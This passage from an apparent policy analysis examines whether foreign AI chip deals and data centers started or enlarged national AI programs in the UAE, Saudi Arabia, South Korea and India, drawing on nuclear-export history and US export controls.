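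Washington may get some of the same control through ownership, because G42 and Core42 will have to become American companies or reapply for their license-free access. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming American means. If G42 became American in a strong sense, the US government could give it orders like the one that led Anthropic to disable its two newest models in June 2026, which could restrain an Emirati national program more than audits would. If G42 only had to register a parent company in Delaware, the change might add very little restraint.

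### How much a cut-off would hurt

A supplier can withhold several things, and the recipient would feel the loss at different speeds. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What the supplier withholds | How soon it hurts | What the recipient still has |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a foreign model | At once | Open-weight models it has downloaded |
| Staff and software for an American-run data center | Within days or weeks | The building, and perhaps the chips |
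| New chips and spare parts | Over one to three years | The chips it already runs |
| Fuel for a power reactor | At the next refueling, often within two years | Spent fuel and trained staff |

A cluster keeps working without new chips, unlike a reactor, which eventually stops producing electricity if it isn't refueled. QAI could keep training models even if the United States never sold Qatar another chip, but it would gradually fall behind the frontier. At the recent pace of growth, a cluster that stayed the same size would shrink by about 90 percent relative to the biggest data center in two years.

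The supplier has most of its power before it delivers. Qatar's authorization runs through 2028, and until then the United States can slow or stop the remaining shipments. Approval can take a long time. The Emirates received their first chips under the May 2025 framework in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Once a national company has a large cluster and people who can use it, cutting off supply would probably come too late to prevent its first frontier model, though it could prevent the third or fourth.

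Deterrence also requires the recipient to know which act would bring the penalty. Taiwan's officials in 1977 knew what the Americans objected to. The American government has not publicly told Qatar or the United Arab Emirates that they would lose their chips if they trained a frontier model, and it may not mind if they try.

Washington is also giving up some of its chances to refuse exports. BIS expects its July rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, and each application would have let it ask questions or add conditions. BIS could still remove a company from the approved list, but doing so would cause a more public dispute than delaying an application. Chavez argued that the Saudi and Emirati deals still needed formal governance and oversight.

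The Emirates also have leverage over the United States. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reported that, at talks in March 2026, American officials called their commitments "ironclad", including continued access to chips for as long as the Emirates could demonstrate good security. The Emirates reaffirmed a plan to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the two countries are military partners. Miller found that Washington waived sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities, and it would have many other priorities in dealing with the Emirates.

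Premise 5 therefore looks fairly secure for the Gulf's national companies. American control is strong against smuggling and Chinese customers, but so far the published terms don't direct it at the outcome the seeding claim predicts. It is a better restraint on countries that rely on hosted compute. AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) explains that the November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that operate data centers there. A Malaysian company that wants to buy these chips to train its own model therefore needs Washington's approval.

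### Fear of a cut-off

Supplier control can also make countries want independence. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) reports that many governments worry about American access to their data and about "kill switches" that would let American companies turn off their systems. CNAS thinks these fears may be overblown, but the shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 makes the worry about losing access reasonable.

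Unpredictable US policy gives countries more reason to seek independence. Within two years the US government published the AI Diffusion Rule, abandoned it, relaxed controls on some chips for China and tightened them for five other countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that middle powers have to be careful about relying on AI systems they don't control, and presents the growth of sovereign AI programs as a result. This is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence from particular governments, and several of those programs began before the latest policy changes.

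The February 2026 declaration in favor of "complete independence" shows that the idea is popular, but not that 100 governments intend to train frontier models. CNAS describes the people who adopted it as delegates from over 100 countries and doesn't say whether they could commit their governments. Nor does CNAS mention any money, deadline or legal obligation. A ministry could still cite the declaration in support of a budget request.

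Governments often buy something quite modest under the name of sovereignty, and neither of the following examples involves a frontier model. Honduras spoke of "technological independence" when it launched a sovereign AI platform in November 2025, but the supplier was MeetKai, a Californian company that worked through the state telecom operator. Britain's AI minister defined sovereignty as having enough strategic leverage to ensure access, and a country could get that leverage by being useful to its supplier.

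Some of these fears have cheaper remedies than a national frontier program. A government that worries about its data can use confidential computing, which lets it run and train models on a foreign company's cloud without the company seeing the data. If it worries that the company will switch off the service, it can download an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. But developers might stop releasing new ones. CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a retreat from its support for open weights. If Beijing did retreat, a country that had planned to rely on Chinese models would have more reason to train its own.

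Pressure can also produce cooperation, as it did in Singapore. The November rule threatened to end Southeast Asia's data-center boom, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). A day after the announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore used their chips. The government also said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The two governments agreed to work out practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. By 1 December, an American official had praised Singapore's cooperation and invited it to help set the standard for trusted data centers.

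This is how Miller would expect a dependent country to behave. Singapore had a lot to lose, so it offered the supplier more visibility into its activities. Its minister for digital development also welcomed the growing presence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which suggests that Singapore is not trying to end its reliance on American AI. Recent versions of SEA-LION, Singapore's national family of models, build on foreign open-weight models.

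Singapore is an easy case, though. It is a small trading city that depends on its reputation, and the Americans were worried about smuggling to China, not about Singapore's own ambitions. A country that wanted its own frontier model might offer the same cooperation publicly while looking for other suppliers in secret, and it would take years to find out.

Dependence seems to lead many countries to want more control but only a few to attempt independence at the frontier. That desire will probably lead to a program mainly in countries that could afford one anyway, such as South Korea and Japan. If so, supplier control may weaken the seeding effect in poorer recipients, which can't replace what they would lose, and strengthen it in richer ones by giving them another reason to spend.

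### India after the 1974 test

When suppliers refuse to sell, whether a country continues its program depends on its determination as well as its ability. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of the Indian nuclear test in May 1974 and ended it permanently two years later. The United States kept supplying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors for a few years, but a 1978 law required customers to put all their nuclear facilities under inspection, which India refused to do. France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to the Indian test, later closed most of the remaining gaps in export controls.

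The refusal clearly delayed nuclear power in India. Canada had designed two similar reactors for a site in Rajasthan. The first began commercial operation in December 1973, and the second, which Indian engineers had to finish without Canadian help, followed in April 1981. In the 1980s India planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it reached less than 3,000. Shortages of money and a weak electricity sector also contributed to the shortfall, along with the refusal of foreign suppliers.

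Domestic production grew at the same time. Indian engineers adapted the Canadian design, built about a dozen reactors of their own and learned to make enough heavy water to export. They still needed some foreign help, including Soviet heavy water for the Rajasthan reactors. When the suppliers' group lifted its ban in 2008, India had a complete but small nuclear industry that was short of uranium.

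Refusal affected the weapons program less because it came too late. India already had the CIRUS reactor and the Trombay reprocessing plant, and in 1985 it started a larger research reactor of its own design. It tested weapons in 1998. A cut-off that comes after the recipient has learned the essential steps mostly hurts the civilian program, because that is the one that depends on imports.

### A smaller Cray and an Indian computer

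In the 1980s India wanted an American supercomputer for weather forecasting. The Pentagon objected because India had a weapons program and close ties to the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration argued about it for years, as The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* recounts. The Commerce Department eventually licensed the mid-powered Cray X-MP/14 instead of the faster model India had asked for.

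The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988 and gave it about three years to build a supercomputer. The centre finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991. The machine used many small processors working together on a problem, a design that was then becoming a serious rival to Cray's.

The American limit delayed India by a few years at most, and only in part, since the forecasters did get a Cray. It almost certainly helped spur the Indian project, although India was already promoting its own electronics industry and other Indian research groups were working on parallel computers. With PARAM, India replaced the American computer maker but still depended on foreign chips, because the processors came from Inmos, a British company.

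PARAM is a useful comparison for national AI programs. When India was refused one product, it built its own system from chips and other components that suppliers would still sell. It could do so because those components were ordinary enough to escape the strictest controls. A country that tried this with a frontier AI cluster today would face controls on the chips themselves and have few alternative suppliers.

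### Chip controls on China

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and later closed some of the loopholes. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months since 2023. The controls could explain that whole gap if Chinese companies would otherwise have been level with American ones, but they probably explain less, because American companies were already ahead before the controls began.

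Chip controls affect more than the quality of models, because companies also need chips to run models for customers and to do experiments. Chatham House accepts that the controls have limited the computing power of Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls therefore seem to cause a short delay in developing the best models, and perhaps a longer one in using them for everything a country might want.

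Chatham House thinks controls will largely fail because of smuggling and because developers can get more out of each chip. It cites DeepSeek's cheap and capable models, which are good evidence that a developer can adapt to fewer chips. But DeepSeek trained its well-known 2024 model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, so the models are poor evidence of independence. Chatham House's other example is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone with a Chinese-made processor. The phone showed that Chinese factories were more advanced than American officials had expected, but making a phone chip is much easier than supplying hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

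Export controls have strongly encouraged China to produce its own chips. Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had good reason to prefer Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers struggled to win them as customers. Afterward, Huawei and its competitors had buyers who could no longer count on the foreign product. When the US government let Nvidia resume sales of a weakened chip in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, partly because of the earlier controls.

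Even so, Beijing set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips. The controls made an existing policy more urgent and gave private companies a reason to cooperate with it. They had little to do with starting China's AI developers, which were already training large models. In all three cases, refusal spurred domestic production of the refused reactors, computers or chips, but none is a clear example of a country starting a new kind of program because a supplier refused.

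### What a fair comparison needs

To estimate the effect of assistance, researchers must decide what would have happened without it. A refused customer can buy from someone else or build its own, as India did, so a country with no chips is a poor comparison for one that received them. Carnegie warns that countries with no other reliable source of advanced chips would have a strong incentive to support Chinese chipmaking.

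Suppose a country with American chips has a 30 percent chance of starting a national frontier program. The table gives made-up chances that the same country would start one if Washington refused to supply the chips.

| Response to refusal | Chance of this response | Chance that a program then follows |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chips and help from another supplier | 50% | 35% |
| Builds its own industry | 20% | 60% |
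| Gives up on large-scale AI | 30% | 5% |

The chance of a program after refusal is 0.5 × 35 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 5, or 31 percent. Assistance adds nothing to that chance, though it seems to add 25 percentage points when compared only with a country that gave up. If the Chinese alternative were weaker, more countries would give up and assistance would matter more, so its effect could change from year to year as Chinese chip production grows.

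The researcher also has to distinguish starting a program from succeeding at it. Refusing assistance might lead more countries to start programs while leaving them with too few chips to get near the frontier. That could be a good outcome for a supplier worried about rivals, but it would still count against the claim that withholding assistance reduces the number of national programs.

India and China are poor guides to how most recipients would respond to refusal. Both were large, had many engineers and wanted self-reliance before suppliers refused them anything. Suppliers also tend to refuse the countries that worry them most, so cases of refusal overrepresent determined buyers. If refused, Qatar might invest in something else.

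The November rule may provide a fairer test. Washington chose the rule's five countries because it saw a higher risk of smuggling there, not because any of them was close to building a frontier model. A researcher could compare what their governments spend on national models over the next few years with spending in similar countries that can still import chips freely. The comparison would be imperfect because smugglers prefer countries with many data centers, and those countries may also have larger AI ambitions. It would also be of little use if American officials granted most of the licenses.

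## Whether national AI ambitions came before the foreign help

If AI assistance simply goes to countries that already wanted their own models, premise 6 fails. A basic test is to check which came first, the ambition or the assistance. A chip deal can't have created an ambition that a government had already announced and funded, though it may have made the ambition bigger.

Foreign help could affect a national program in three ways:

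- Help started the ambition. Before the deal the country had no model of its own and no plan for one, and afterward it had both.
- Help enlarged an existing ambition. The country was already training models, and after the deal it trained bigger ones, spent more or aimed higher, ideally with what the deal supplied.
- Help replaced the ambition. Work on national models slowed while money and staff moved into hosting foreign companies' chips and reselling their models.

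The first pattern would strongly support the seeding claim, the second would support it less strongly, and the third would count against it.

The table lists the main dates for the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and India, using the announcement date for deals and the public release date for models.

| Country | First state-backed large model | First declared aim of independent or frontier capability | First large foreign chip or data-center deals |
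|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Noor, April 2022 | March 2023 | Cerebras, July 2023; Stargate UAE, May 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM, by May 2024 | May 2025 | Google Cloud, October 2024; Nvidia and Amazon, May 2025 |
| South Korea | Five competition entries, December 2025 | February 2025 | Amazon, June 2025; Nvidia, October 2025 |
| India | Param-1, May 2025 | March 2024 | Nvidia with Reliance and Tata, September 2023 |

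Based on these dates, the ambition came before the foreign help in the Emirates and South Korea. Saudi Arabia had a model before its big deals, but it declared its larger aims in the same week as the biggest deal. In India a foreign deal came first, though that depends heavily on what counts as the start of the ambition.

### The Emirates before Stargate

The United Arab Emirates appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Oxford University began training Emirati officials in AI the next year. Neither step was a plan to build a frontier model, and hardly any government had such a plan at the time.

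The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research center owned by the Abu Dhabi government, released the first large model in April 2022. The model, Noor, is an Arabic model with 10 billion parameters. TII trained it with LightOn, a French AI company, on 128 Nvidia chips, according to the press release *Technology Innovation Institute Announces Launch of NOOR* (2022). An Emirati doctoral student on the team credited training workshops with preparing the staff for the project. Premise 4 predicts this kind of learning, although a press release is unlikely to include complaints.

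TII announced Falcon, a more general model with 40 billion parameters, on 15 March 2023, more than two years before Stargate UAE. TII's *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM* (2023) presented it as an advance in the country's "sovereign capabilities in AI". *'Cheaper and faster' ChatGPT rival being built in Abu Dhabi* (Warner, 2023), published the same day, described Falcon as a competitor to OpenAI, DeepMind and Google.

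The ambition grew quickly that year. In the autumn the Falcon team released a 180-billion-parameter version, which *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) placed among the world's top three, beside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The comparison shows what the team was aiming at, though few people outside Abu Dhabi would have ranked the model that high. The head of Abu Dhabi's research council spoke in similar terms when the government set up a company to sell services based on Falcon, saying the country could now "compete and collaborate with frontline technology nations", according to DGE, the emirate's department for government services.

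So the UAE's AI ambitions didn't begin with Stargate. The country had foreign help from the beginning, but that help is hard to date. TII trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud. No government signed a treaty for this, and Amazon would have rented the same chips to other commercial customers. A researcher who counted only formal AI deals, as Fuhrmann counted nuclear agreements, would record no assistance to the UAE in the months when its engineers first learned to train a large model.

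The Jais models fit the nuclear pattern better. In July 2023 G42 and the American chip company Cerebras announced a series of jointly built supercomputers, beginning with Condor Galaxy 1 in California. A month later *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) described an Arabic-centered model with 13 billion parameters, trained on that machine. *Jais 2* (2026) describes its successor, which has up to 70 billion parameters and used Condor Galaxy 1 and 2. A foreign partnership therefore supplied the hardware for both generations. But Cerebras is still one of the developers of Jais 2, so it is hard to say whether the Emirati partners could build a third generation alone.

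### K2 Horizon and the deals with OpenAI

The Stargate UAE deal was for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and nationwide access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described the deal as part of a program to help governments "build sovereign AI capability", although the main product would be OpenAI's own models.

In the same month, May 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, founded the Institute of Foundation Models. On 3 September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. It published the weights, training data and code. The university had been working on K2 models since 2024, so this work began before Stargate.

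Stargate's chips almost certainly did not contribute to K2 Horizon. The first advanced chips under the American agreement reached the Emirates only in May 2026. According to the K2 team's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team used Nvidia H200s, an older type than the chips planned for Stargate, in servers configured like those used for the institute's previous model.

The report also makes it possible to check whether Emirati training runs have grown. A common rule of thumb is that

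training operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments that a model reads during training. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and the K2 Horizon flagship uses about 24 billion of its 375 billion parameters. These estimates cover the main stage of training.

| Model | Year | Parameters in use | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
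| K2 Horizon, 32-billion version | 2026 | 32 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon, flagship | 2026 | 24 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The largest K2 Horizon training run therefore used only slightly more computation than Falcon-180B's had three years earlier, and the flagship model's run used less. All six K2 Horizon models together took about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model when Falcon came out, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, five times as many as Falcon-180B. A leading model trained with 10²⁶ operations would use 24 times as many as the largest K2 Horizon run. By this measure, the Emirates have fallen further behind since 2023.

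The institute also didn't need anything near the size of Stargate. If each H200 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 2,000 of them could finish the largest run in about two months. G42's planned share of American chips was 50 times that many each year.

Better data and methods have nevertheless made the models much stronger. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026), the flagship scored 47 on an independent index of AI tests, 30 points above its predecessor. The K2 team reports that the model came first or second on most coding and agent tests against four open-weight models from around the same time. It also beat GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, on one test of using software tools. It did worse on expert-level science, and the comparison with open models did not include Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3.

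That puts K2 Horizon around the near-frontier rung of the ladder of outcomes. It easily passes the test of control, but it is borderline on ambition. According to MBZUAI (2026), the institute built the flagship to compete with leading open-weight models. That is roughly South Korea's target too, but the institute is pursuing it on a far smaller scale.

The institute has also become more independent since the Stargate deal. Its 2025 model K2-Think began as a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The next version, released in January 2026, used the institute's own base model, and PYMNTS's *UAE's MBZUAI Launches Fully Sovereign AI Model* quotes the university calling it "fully sovereign". The American deals may have contributed indirectly, because the UAE had promised Washington to keep Chinese technology away from its chips, which gave it a reason to stop building its flagship on a Chinese model. However,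 no Emirati official appears to have given this as the reason, and a university might want its own base model anyway.

### Reports that the Emirates don't aim to rival American developers

A week after the Stargate announcement, the Emirati investment minister, Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, said the United States and China were trying to "boil the ocean" with AI, while smaller countries like his had to "fry the fish". Schwartz (2025), in *‘Boil the ocean’ vs. ‘fry the fish’*, explains that frying the fish meant putting AI to specific uses, such as the country's passport and permit system.

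Other Emirati statements since then have been similar. In May 2026 the ambassador in Washington said the country was "all in on American tech", according to the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business, and links this to the planned Abu Dhabi campus. Lee (2026) reported in November that regional funds were discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. A government whose funds own part of OpenAI would gain if OpenAI stayed ahead.

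The plainest statement of the Emirates' aims, in i24NEWS's *UAE bets on US AI as Gulf emerges as battleground* (2026), is also the weakest evidence. The article reported that the Emirates were "not trying to compete directly" with the United States on the most advanced models or chips, but it relies on an interview with one political analyst and cites no government document. The ambassador, for his part, was speaking to an American audience while his country waited for more American chips.

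People closer to the models sound different. At the launch of K2 Horizon, MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, praised "a country that decided to build AI rather than wait for it". He told Reuters that the goal was to set a standard for openness (*Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, 2026). In July, when G42 joined an alliance that Nvidia had started, Xiao called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, 2026).

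These positions are easier to reconcile if the aim is influence abroad. Fortune (2025) described Emirati open-source research as a way to build soft power, and a model can serve that purpose without being the best in the world. The Emirates also wanted to sell AI abroad before Stargate. In September 2023, the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, told Axios that the country wanted to provide AI for countries that couldn't develop their own (*UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers*, 2023).

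Still, the Emirates' target has become more modest. In 2023 the Falcon team compared itself with OpenAI and Google, whereas in 2026 MBZUAI compared its models mainly with open ones of similar size. Stargate may have encouraged this by giving the Emirates a good way to profit from American models. But the cost of staying at the frontier rose for everyone, which explains the change at least as well. TII's new Falcon models had already shrunk to 11 billion parameters or fewer in 2024, a year before Stargate and soon after the United States tightened chip exports to the region.

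### Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and HUMAIN

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency founded in 2019, developed ALLaM, an Arabic and English model that IBM began offering on its AI platform in May 2024. ALLaM's developers built some versions on Meta's Llama 2 and trained others from scratch. The King Abdullah University of Science and Technology had reportedly ordered about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2023. Saudi Arabia therefore had a state-backed model, and the means to train another, before it signed its biggest deals.

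Those deals came with a much larger ambition. The government launched HUMAIN on 12 May 2025, during the week of President Trump's visit. Chavez describes the company's mission as building everything from data centers to specialized language models. HUMAIN announced its Nvidia and Amazon agreements almost immediately after the launch. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the company, and the Saudi sovereign wealth fund owns it.

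The company and the deals arrived together, so we can't tell from their dates which caused the other. Officials had probably planned both for months. If Washington had told them early in 2025 that it would not sell the chips, they might have founded a smaller company, or none. Of the four countries, Saudi Arabia is the most plausible case of access to foreign hardware creating the scale of a national ambition, though ALLaM shows that this access didn't create the whole ambition.

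HUMAIN took over ALLaM and in August 2025 launched a chatbot based on a 34-billion-parameter version. In November the US government authorized the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for the Gulf's chips, 35,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. A 34-billion-parameter model needs only a small part of this capacity.

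HUMAIN seems to plan to rent out much of the rest. According to Chavez, it aims to handle 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030, with 6.6 gigawatts of capacity. It could meet this target by hosting other companies' workloads, without training a good model itself, and one of its largest projects since 2025 is a 500-megawatt data center for the American developer xAI. Rental income could also pay for HUMAIN's own research, as it does for some cloud companies, so the hosting business doesn't prove that HUMAIN has given up on developing models. There is no sign yet of a national model on the scale of the hardware.

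### South Korea's program and the Nvidia deal

South Korean companies were training large models well before the government took an interest. Naver presented HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters, in May 2021, when only a handful of companies had built a model that large.

The state's own plans date from early 2025. In February the national AI committee announced a project to build a world-class language model and a plan to buy 10,000 advanced chips. In August the science ministry chose five teams for the national competition, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. At the end of that month the government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won on AI in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

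Nvidia announced its supply deal on 31 October 2025, after all of these decisions. It promised more than 260,000 chips, including up to 50,000 for the government. The rest were for Naver and the industrial groups Samsung, SK and Hyundai. Discussions between Nvidia and its Korean customers must have begun earlier, and officials may have planned their budget expecting the chips. But South Korea had been buying from Nvidia for years, so its ministry could expect to get a few thousand more without a special agreement.

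The order of events suggests a selection effect, in which Nvidia offered South Korea a very large supply of chips because the country already had money, engineers and plans. South Korea also had leverage, since SK and Samsung make memory that Nvidia needs. Simply comparing South Korea with countries that had no such deal would make it look as if the chips had caused an ambition that existed before they were offered.

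The program did grow after the deal. In December 2025 the five teams presented their first models, the largest of which was SK Telecom's, with 519 billion parameters. The plan for the frontier project followed in October 2026, but Korean officials connected it with Claude Mythos, not Nvidia. The total AI budget for 2027 is 9.4 trillion won, slightly less than for 2026, so the government seems to be moving existing money to frontier work more than adding new money.

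Nvidia's chips greatly affect what South Korea can attempt, because most of the frontier project's public money is spent on them. The evidence shows at most that foreign supply enlarged the program by making a bigger version feasible. South Korea wanted that bigger version for other reasons.

### The IndiaAI Mission and its subsidized chips

In September 2023 Nvidia announced partnerships with two of India's largest business groups, Reliance and Tata. The Reliance deal included a plan for a foundation model in Indian languages. In March 2024 the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year program worth about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion. The program was to provide computing power and support Indian models.

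India's is the only one of the four records in which a large foreign chip deal clearly came before the government's declared aim. But the government's policy institute had published a national AI strategy in 2018 and had proposed a public AI computing facility, AIRAWAT, by 2020. The first AIRAWAT machine, which used Nvidia chips, was running by mid-2023. The foreign deals went to private companies. Nvidia could have helped to start the government's mission, but the mission looks more like an expansion of the government's earlier plans than an imitation of Reliance's plans.

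Under the mission, Indian cloud companies buy most of the chips and rent them to Indian developers, and the government pays part of the rent. By late 2025 the scheme covered about 38,000 chips at an average price of roughly 65 rupees (less than one dollar) an hour. It gives foreign hardware to start-ups and universities that could not sign a deal with Nvidia themselves, and all of them have an interest in keeping the subsidy.

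The mission's largest early award went to the start-up Sarvam, which received the use of 4,096 H100 chips in April 2025. In February 2026 Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. The first model from BharatGen, a state-funded group of public universities, had only 2.9 billion parameters in May 2025. The government has since promised BharatGen almost 10 billion rupees to work up to a trillion-parameter model.

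Other recipients have stayed closer to their suppliers. Gnani, a speech-technology company that the mission selected in 2025, released a 30-billion-parameter model in October 2026. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* that it started from one of Nvidia's open models. The team added 32,000 word fragments to the model's vocabulary, so that text in eight Indian languages takes 39 percent fewer tokens. Reinforcement learning made the model better at mathematics and science, but because the rewards didn't require an answer in the user's language, the share of English answers to certain Indian-language questions rose from 9 percent to 92 percent. Having diagnosed this failure, the team knows much more than one that rents a chatbot, but it has not learned to build a base model.

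India's aims have therefore grown along with its supply of chips, from small research models to a planned model with a trillion parameters. But another explanation for the timing is DeepSeek's release of R1, which showed that a company with limited hardware could build a strong model. Days later, in January 2025, the IT minister invited proposals for national foundation models. Funding has lagged behind the plans. The mission's budget for 2026–27 is 10 billion rupees, half the amount first planned for the year before. Meanwhile, Google and Microsoft have promised about $32 billion for Indian data centers and related projects, some 26 times the mission's five-year budget. If those companies hire most of the good engineers, hosting foreign data centers could crowd out the national models.

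### Where each country belongs

None of the four is a clear case of foreign help starting a national AI ambition. The placements below are provisional, and the last column lists evidence that would change them.

| Country | Closest pattern so far | What would change the placement |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Early help enlarged the ambition, and Stargate added hosting beside it | A national training run near 10²⁶ operations on G42's chips would show that Stargate enlarged it too. A next K2 model built on a foreign one would suggest replacement. |
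| Saudi Arabia | Between enlarged and replaced | Figures on how many of HUMAIN's chips train ALLaM and how many it rents out |
| South Korea | Enlarged, though mostly for other reasons | Budget papers showing that the 2025 plans depended on a promise from Nvidia |
| India | Enlarged | Government papers from 2023 showing that the Nvidia deals prompted the mission would make it a case of help starting the ambition |

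The United Arab Emirates follows two patterns at once. G42 earns money from hosting and selling AI services, while MBZUAI trains models, and each can succeed without the other giving up its plans. By contrast, in India's nuclear program, Bhabha's department controlled both the reactors and the plutonium. Where different institutions do the hosting and the training, the hosting companies may make a lot of money without supporting the development of a frontier model.

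### Help without a program, and a program without much help

Norway and Ireland are some evidence that assistance does not reliably lead to frontier programs. In July 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate Norway, with plans for 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Norway is one of the few small countries that could pay for a frontier program, because it has one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds. The state supports models for the Norwegian language but has announced no attempt at the frontier, though the deal is still very new. Ireland has hosted American companies' data centers for well over a decade, though more for ordinary cloud computing than for AI chips. Data centers now use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, yet Ireland has no national frontier program.

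Both countries mostly received hosted compute, which should teach recipients less than any other form of assistance. So they are evidence against the broad claim that civilian AI assistance leads to national frontier programs, but hardly evidence against the narrower claim that supplying chips to national developers does.

Russia shows the opposite combination. Since 2022, sanctions have cut it off from legal supplies of advanced American chips, but its largest bank, the state-controlled Sberbank, has kept developing its GigaChat models. In November 2025 Sberbank published the weights of a version with 702 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as the K2 Horizon flagship, and said it had trained the model from scratch.

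Russia has always had some foreign help. Sberbank built its first AI supercomputers from Nvidia chips before the sanctions, some chips still arrive through other countries, and its engineers can read the same papers as engineers elsewhere. Russia's government is also in open conflict with the West, which gives it a strong security motive for independence. The Russian case therefore suggests that a determined state needs little current assistance to keep a program going, but it is poor evidence about how programs begin.

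### What four cases over a few years cannot show

The four countries all have both large deals and national models, so they don't show how often assistance leads to a program. To estimate that rate, a researcher would have to compare every country that received chips or data centers, including the many that did nothing further, with similar countries that received neither.

Four countries is a small sample even for checking whether help *ever* starts an ambition. If assistance had started the ambition in half of all countries with national models, the chance of finding no such country among four picked at random would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If the share were 30 percent, the chance would be 24 percent. Finding none among four therefore does little to rule out shares below one half.

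It may also be too early to see an effect in the UAE. India conducted its first nuclear test 18 years after agreeing with Canada on the CIRUS reactor. Stargate UAE was announced only 19 months ago, and its first chips arrived seven months ago. AI projects move faster than reactors, but any constituency that grows out of Stargate may not have requested funding yet.

Several events also affected every country at once. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Claude Mythos in April 2026. South Korea and India announced national model projects within weeks of R1. Since the largest chip deals also fall in 2025, almost any measure of ambition will rise after them, whether or not the deals had any effect.

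Public dates can also mislead, perhaps in the opposite direction from the nuclear case. Governments hid their weapons programs, so historians tend to date them too late. Governments have good reasons to announce AI plans early and overstate them, which makes their ambitions look older than the serious work. Procurement records and engineers' start dates would be harder to exaggerate than a minister's speech.
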